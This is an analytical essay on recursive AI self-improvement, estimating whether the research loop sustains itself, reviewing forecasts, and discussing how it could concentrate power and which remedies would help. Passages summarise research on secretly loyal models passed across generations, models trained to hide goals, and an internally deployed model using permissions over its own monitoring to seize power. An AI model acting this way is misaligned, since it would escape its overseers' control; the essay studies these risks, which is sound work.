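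Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because one year of faster progress isn't enough to determine *r*. Progress speeds up when AI first takes over work that people used to do, whether *r* is 1.2 or 0.8. The difference appears only later, when the gains from that handover have to produce further gains.

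### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The growth model assumed that AI does all the research. Today it does only part of it, so Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, use a more general test. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of software) > 1

The estimate measures capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's index. Based on the past relation between compute and the ECI, doubling software efficiency should add about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, passing the test would require those 4.5 points to double research input, or 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

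The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Even if they were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. A doubling of software would then raise research input by a little under half, which gives the loop just over half the strength it needs.

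Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 3% per point, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger, or ten times if labour is only half of research input. These figures match Naam's September estimate of five to ten times. Much of the difference between "halfway there" and "nowhere near" therefore depends on how far one trusts people's impressions of their own productivity.

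All these figures are averages over a period in which AI got much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the gain per point has been rising. In Anthropic's polls, self-reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the company's strongest internal model. If that were accurate and labour were all that mattered, the loop would pass the test as long as the two models are less than 4.5 points apart. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out seven weeks after the paper, so the calibration doesn't include it.

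The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sudden change. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. He also thinks AI research offers many easy gains to anyone persistent enough to try everything. If he is right, averages over the past two years are a bad guide to the next year.

Uneven progress could slow the loop. If half the cost of training a model comes from work that AI can't make cheaper, Amdahl's law limits the gain in efficiency to a doubling. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress passes the test for a while and then stalls until AI learns to help with the remaining parts.

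In a second loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make better AI. The strengths of the two loops add up, so together they could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. But this second loop has to wait for construction, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues also doesn't settle how fast a self-improvement loop could raise capabilities, although its co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have access to private data.

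### Public trends and the forecasts since November

A loop with *r* above 1 should make capability curves bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Overall, a pair of straight lines fitted those three best, with one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. This looks more like a single change of method than an accelerating loop, although several upward-bending curves did nearly as well.

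The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on that kind of problem. The other three measures rely heavily on verifiable tasks in mathematics and programming.

Even linear growth on the ECI is very fast progress. At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year, effective compute grows more than eightfold annually. Naam cites a rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% time horizon, which means the horizon would double about every four months. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of four hours in early 2026. At this doubling rate, the horizon would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in early 2028, or in early 2027 at twice the pace. These figures are for benchmark tasks, but Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at Google at about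 nine minutes, even shorter than at OpenAI.

METR's assessment changed many forecasts more than any public trend had. The AI Futures Project is a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give these dates:

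| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research judgement continue in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The gain in research speed per ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

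The methods are less independent than they look, because they draw on the same few figures from Anthropic and METR. The earliest date is also the most fragile. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of this much acceleration by November, so the filtered model keeps only runs that seemed very unlikely then. If METR's estimate is too high, those are the wrong runs to keep. Adding an estimate of the acceleration in May also moves the date later.

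The speed of progress surprised many forecasters. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around 2030, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself.

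These forecasters know one another and read the same evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small community whose premises many people dispute, and quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR has since measured.

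### If world models or robots prove necessary

A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need a body, so the forecasts for 2027 could come true even if LeCun is right about language models, though the consequences might be more limited. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Because the loop requires only the narrow kind, AI research could accelerate for years while robots and other physical technologies improved at roughly their present pace.

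If the missing ingredient is a world model that can learn from existing video and simulators, the delay might be short. Nobody can tell how long companies would take to find the right design, but once they had it, they could train the model on chips they already own, and automated researchers could start improving it at once.

Robots that have to learn from real experience would take longer, because physical data come in slowly. Suppose reaching human-level AI would take ten more years at the normal pace, with five spent on software and then five on collecting physical data. Making the software part ten times as fast would cut the total to five and a half years, and making it infinitely fast would save only another six months.

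Larger robot fleets would shorten the remaining five years, and so would an algorithm that learns more from each hour of data. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover such an algorithm, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad. But AI researchers have been trying for decades to make systems learn from few examples, and finding such an algorithm would probably take the kind of research judgement that AI has so far shown least.

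## What the choice of path means for concentration of power

A self-improvement loop that worked for only one developer could give it capabilities nobody else has, whereas one that made every developer twice as fast would leave them in the same order. Power could concentrate in one company, in a few people inside a company, or in one state. Reducing one kind of concentration can increase another. For example, if a government merged its country's AI laboratories to stay ahead of a foreign rival, whoever ran the merged project would have more power than any chief executive has now.

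### How a loop widens a lead

Suppose two developers are progressing at the same pace, with one four months ahead. If the leader then doubles its pace and the rival doesn't, over the next year the leader makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival makes 12. The lead grows to 4 + 24 − 12 = 16 months.

The result depends heavily on what the rival does:

| What the rival does | Its progress in the year | The leader's advantage afterwards |
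|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 12 months | 16 months |
| Speeds up by 40% | 17 months | 11 months |
| Doubles its pace after six months | 18 months | 10 months |
| Copies each advance four months after the leader makes it | 20 months | 8 months |
| Doubles its pace immediately | 24 months | 4 months |

All the figures are in months of progress at the old pace. The rival that copies is never more than four months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability doubles because the leader makes more progress in those four months. So the difference between two developers' models can grow even when the time lag between them stays steady.

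The example also assumes that the leader's new pace lasts. If its pace doubled again after six months, it would end the year 28 months ahead of a rival that never sped up. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the leader will slow down first because it reaches the hard problems first.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the doubling in this example, but Anthropic hasn't clearly pulled away from its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, when its models were temporarily weaker in practical use. Its revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. Presumably rivals were speeding up too, or hadn't yet fallen far enough behind for Anthropic's research to show in its products.

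### Models that outsiders never see

A company can also keep its lead out of sight. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examine internal deployment for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their argument about power goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so its best model may be worth more as a researcher than as a product.
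2. Releasing the model would let competitors use it too, which is a reason to hold it back.
3. The model helps to build a better one, which then takes over its research work.
4. If the gains come from software, the company doesn't need a conspicuous new data centre, and outsiders get no warning.
5. The people who control the models gain economic and political power faster than regulators, or anyone else, can respond.

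There was limited evidence for this at the time. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and had finished a voice-cloning system more than a year before making it available. Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra are later examples of unreleased models, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, so holding a model back doesn't prove that a company is keeping an advantage for itself.

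Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed-up with a model that "triples" the rate of progress in algorithms. In their calculation, the yearly improvement in efficiency rises from threefold to ninefold, so a year's progress takes six months. That doubles the rate, because a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold improvement each year. The doubling happens to match METR's later estimate for Anthropic's overall pace, though METR measured capability rather than efficiency.

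The second step is probably the weakest, because the company needs money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and the computing to serve its customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That surplus pays for much of the research, and a company that stopped selling good models would lose it to competitors. But a company can sell its second-best model and keep the best one for its own researchers. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill already went to training, research and internal use.

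The law does little to make internal models visible. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most use "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. A broad definition doesn't help much until a regulator enforces it, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that in practice most obligations begin when a company releases a system to outsiders.

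Internal models may also have fewer restrictions than public ones. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. A model that does research may need permission to change code and training data, and perhaps the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues also worry that a model with hidden goals could use these permissions to gain power for itself, which would leave nobody at the company in control.

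### Staff who could refuse or report

Employees can influence the companies because the companies need them. They can object in public, as those who signed the July letter did, or they can resign, talk to journalists, or refuse to build something.

AI developers may soon need their human employees less. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two, each frontier laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. If a company had 3,000 human employees and 300,000 AI researchers, a strike by all the humans might barely slow it down.

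Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) takes this much further. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, and historically that has limited what rulers can do. Forethought thinks advanced AI could remove the limit in three ways:

- A leader could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to that leader.
- An executive could have AI researchers make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until a government or an army bought one of its descendants.
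- A few people could keep the best AI for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to themselves.

Recursive self-improvement matters most for secret loyalties. Today, making a prominent model secretly loyal would take a lot of technical work, and somebody on the team would probably notice. If AI did all the work, an executive might not have to involve another person. The loyalty could also survive for many generations of models if each helped train the next.

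Forethought's scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and the routes through loyal or hacked military systems also require armies to use autonomous weapons widely. Neither condition is met today. Forethought also at least partly accepts several other objections. AI isn't loyal to its developer's chief executive by default, and there will be pressure to make it obey the law. But executives and heads of state have legitimate authority, so it is hard to specify exactly when an AI should refuse them. Researchers have trained models that hide their goals, but this deception is still basic and easy to find. Detection methods will improve too, although an outside auditor may have weaker AI than the company it is checking.

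Would-be coup leaders would also have to trust the AI without people to keep it in check. As Forethought notes, a misaligned system might help with the coup and then take power itself, but this risk would deter only a leader who recognised it.

A coup is a distant risk that depends on many conditions. Losing the employees who could object is a much nearer risk, because it requires only AI good enough to replace most of a research team. This matters even if executives mean well, because they could make a serious mistake that an experienced employee would once have caught.

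Formal control is already concentrated. Under the structure Anthropic proposed for its stock-market listing, a special share would give Dario Amodei and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would elect most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This could protect safety work from impatient shareholders. It also means that much depends on seven people, and on employees whose votes might matter less to the founders if AI took over their jobs.

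### How long leads have lasted

So far, no company has kept a clear lead for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has stayed on top for much more than three months. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

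This seems to be a count of models, so it exaggerates how often the leading company changed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April. The differences at the top can also be too small to mean much. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide. The data are stronger evidence that several companies were close together than that any one of them was ahead.

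Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, haven't been far behind either. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. It had earlier estimated three months and seven points. Eight points is still a sizable gap, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

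The lag also depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Coding is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, so followers may be able to start their own loop fairly soon after the leader.

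Among states, the gap has been larger. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. If American developers doubled their pace for a year while Chinese ones didn't, a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months. But Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so each release narrows both the American companies' lead and the United States' lead.

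All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and they might not hold if the best models stayed private. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. A rival that matches its public models on the day they come out is still six months behind the private ones. If the leader has doubled its pace, it makes as much progress in those six months as it used to make in a year. Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy, because rivals can't study its answers or train their own models on them.

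The public record is therefore good evidence that rivals can catch up with a published model, but it can't rule out a larger private lead. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic doesn't settle whether such a lead exists.

### Computing power and capital

A rival that knows how to catch up still has to pay for the chips. Observer reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An earlier version gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune article. Figures published before that were lower, partly because they covered different contracts and periods. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the company had redacted the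 total from its first public filing.

Because the payments run until 2045, the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is a better guide to what Anthropic spends now than the total. That is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, although it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The roughly $650 million that Recursive Superintelligence has raised would cover just over three days of Anthropic's payments that year.

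A start-up can still follow the leader without matching its spending. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much training compute as OpenAI, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. More spending also doesn't guarantee a lead. xAI seems to have used over seven times as much compute on Grok 4 as OpenAI used on GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

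Capital protects the leading developers more when compute is a severe bottleneck, because power then goes to whoever owns the hardware. If the bottleneck is mild, a newcomer could catch up by copying or discovering a few good methods, so secrecy is a more important barrier than capital.

Anthropic tells investors that it has to commit so early because it expects computing power to remain scarce. In September, it planned to spend $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report. Contracts like these secure chips that rivals might otherwise get. They could also ruin a company that lost its lead, because it would still have to pay.

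Anthropic also depends on its competitors for much of this capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with computing power, invest in it, sell its models and build their own. It has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. If one of these suppliers thought Anthropic was about to get far ahead of its competitors, it might have good reason to raise prices or sell Anthropic less computing power when the contracts allowed. Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing chips and data centres itself.

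The need for capital therefore gives an advantage to a small group of companies more than to any one of them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) said that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", and pointed to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Suppliers' guarantees also link the companies' finances. Under one $63 billion financing deal, Broadcom, which makes chips for Anthropic, could owe lenders about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. A government might find it hard to let such a company fail, or to order it to stop training.

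### If progress depends on robots or a new architecture

Robots would shift some of that power to manufacturers and to countries with many manufacturers. China would be well placed because of its industrial policy and many robot makers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. At 20 hours a day, the yearly cost would drop from about $131,000 to less than $7,300. Whoever reached mass production first could undercut everyone else, then use the income to build more factories.

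A lead in robots would grow more slowly than a lead in software but might last longer. A rival can copy a training method much faster than it can build a factory, and a large fleet of robots keeps producing data that only its owner has. But factories are hard to hide, so a government would notice a rival building a million robots, while the intelligence explosion that Stix and colleagues describe could begin without any visible sign.

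A physical path also requires more people at first, including builders, technicians and operators, who, like researchers, can refuse to take part or report what is happening. That protection would weaken as the robots improved. Capable robots could eventually concentrate power within a state more than software alone could, because a ruler who had them would no longer need soldiers.

A new architecture might give outsiders a better chance. If AMI Labs found a design that learned much more from each hour of video, the largest companies' stock of chips would be less of an advantage. To some extent, this happened with the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI used it to build GPT-4 and led the field for a year.

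But the biggest companies are better prepared now. They can assign thousands of AI agents to adapt a promising design, and they have the chips to train it at full scale. They can also buy or finance its inventors, as AMD has done with World Labs, Google with Discovery Loop and OpenAI with Physical Intelligence. If the inventors published their design, it would probably help every large developer at once. A secret design would give a start-up more of an advantage, but the start-up would need chips to use it, and the companies that sell access to chips are often its rivals.

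A new architecture could change which companies lead without making their number much larger. It would open the field to many more companies only if it also needed far less computing power and bigger training runs didn't soon improve it further.

### What each remedy would change

Proposals to limit these kinds of power tend to help with one more than another:

| Remedy | One company over its rivals | A few people inside a company | One state over others |
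|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Little effect | Harder to hide misuse | Little effect |
| Disclosure of internal models | Rivals learn what is possible | Harder to act in secret | Other states get a warning |
| Shared access to the best models | Smaller lead | No exclusive control | Smaller lead, if access crosses borders |
| Several suppliers for governments and armies | No single supplier dominates | One company's hidden loyalties do less damage | No direct effect |
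| Joint pacing | Lead can't widen, but the order may freeze | More time for oversight | Works only with international agreement |

Outside evaluators can partly replace the employees who might have objected, but only if they have access that an executive can't withdraw and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic's October agreement with METR partly meets these conditions, but Anthropic could presumably end it. Stix and colleagues also propose an oversight board inside each company, which has the same weakness unless the board can overrule the chief executive.

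Stix and colleagues want companies to describe a model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. In return, a government might offer energy or better security. These disclosures would reveal a company's private lead, but if only the head of government's own officials received them, power would move from the company to those officials. Forethought therefore wants the legislature to have technical expertise too, and recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

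Sharing access is the most direct way to counter a widening lead, and also the most dangerous. If several independent groups can use the strongest model, none has an overwhelming advantage in hacking or persuasion. But if the model can find weaknesses in software, criminals could use it for that too. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks for work in cybersecurity and biomedicine. That limits misuse, but the company still chooses who gets access, and it can keep a stronger model for itself.

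Joint pacing, which Amodei and others have called for, could prevent the 16-month lead in the example by keeping the leader at its old pace. But it could also protect the companies already ahead. If everyone must move at the same speed, a company four months behind stays four months behind. Audits and evaluators are also harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will pace itself only if the whole industry does, so its plan wouldn't give rivals a chance to catch up.

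A rule that applied only to the most capable models would have the opposite effect. If the leader halved its pace and a rival four months behind kept going, the rival would catch up in eight months. The limit would then apply to both, and other companies could catch up too. This would spread power among more companies, but more companies would have dangerous models and regulators would have more of them to watch. The leaders would also have less reason to accept the rule voluntarily, so it would probably have to come from a government.
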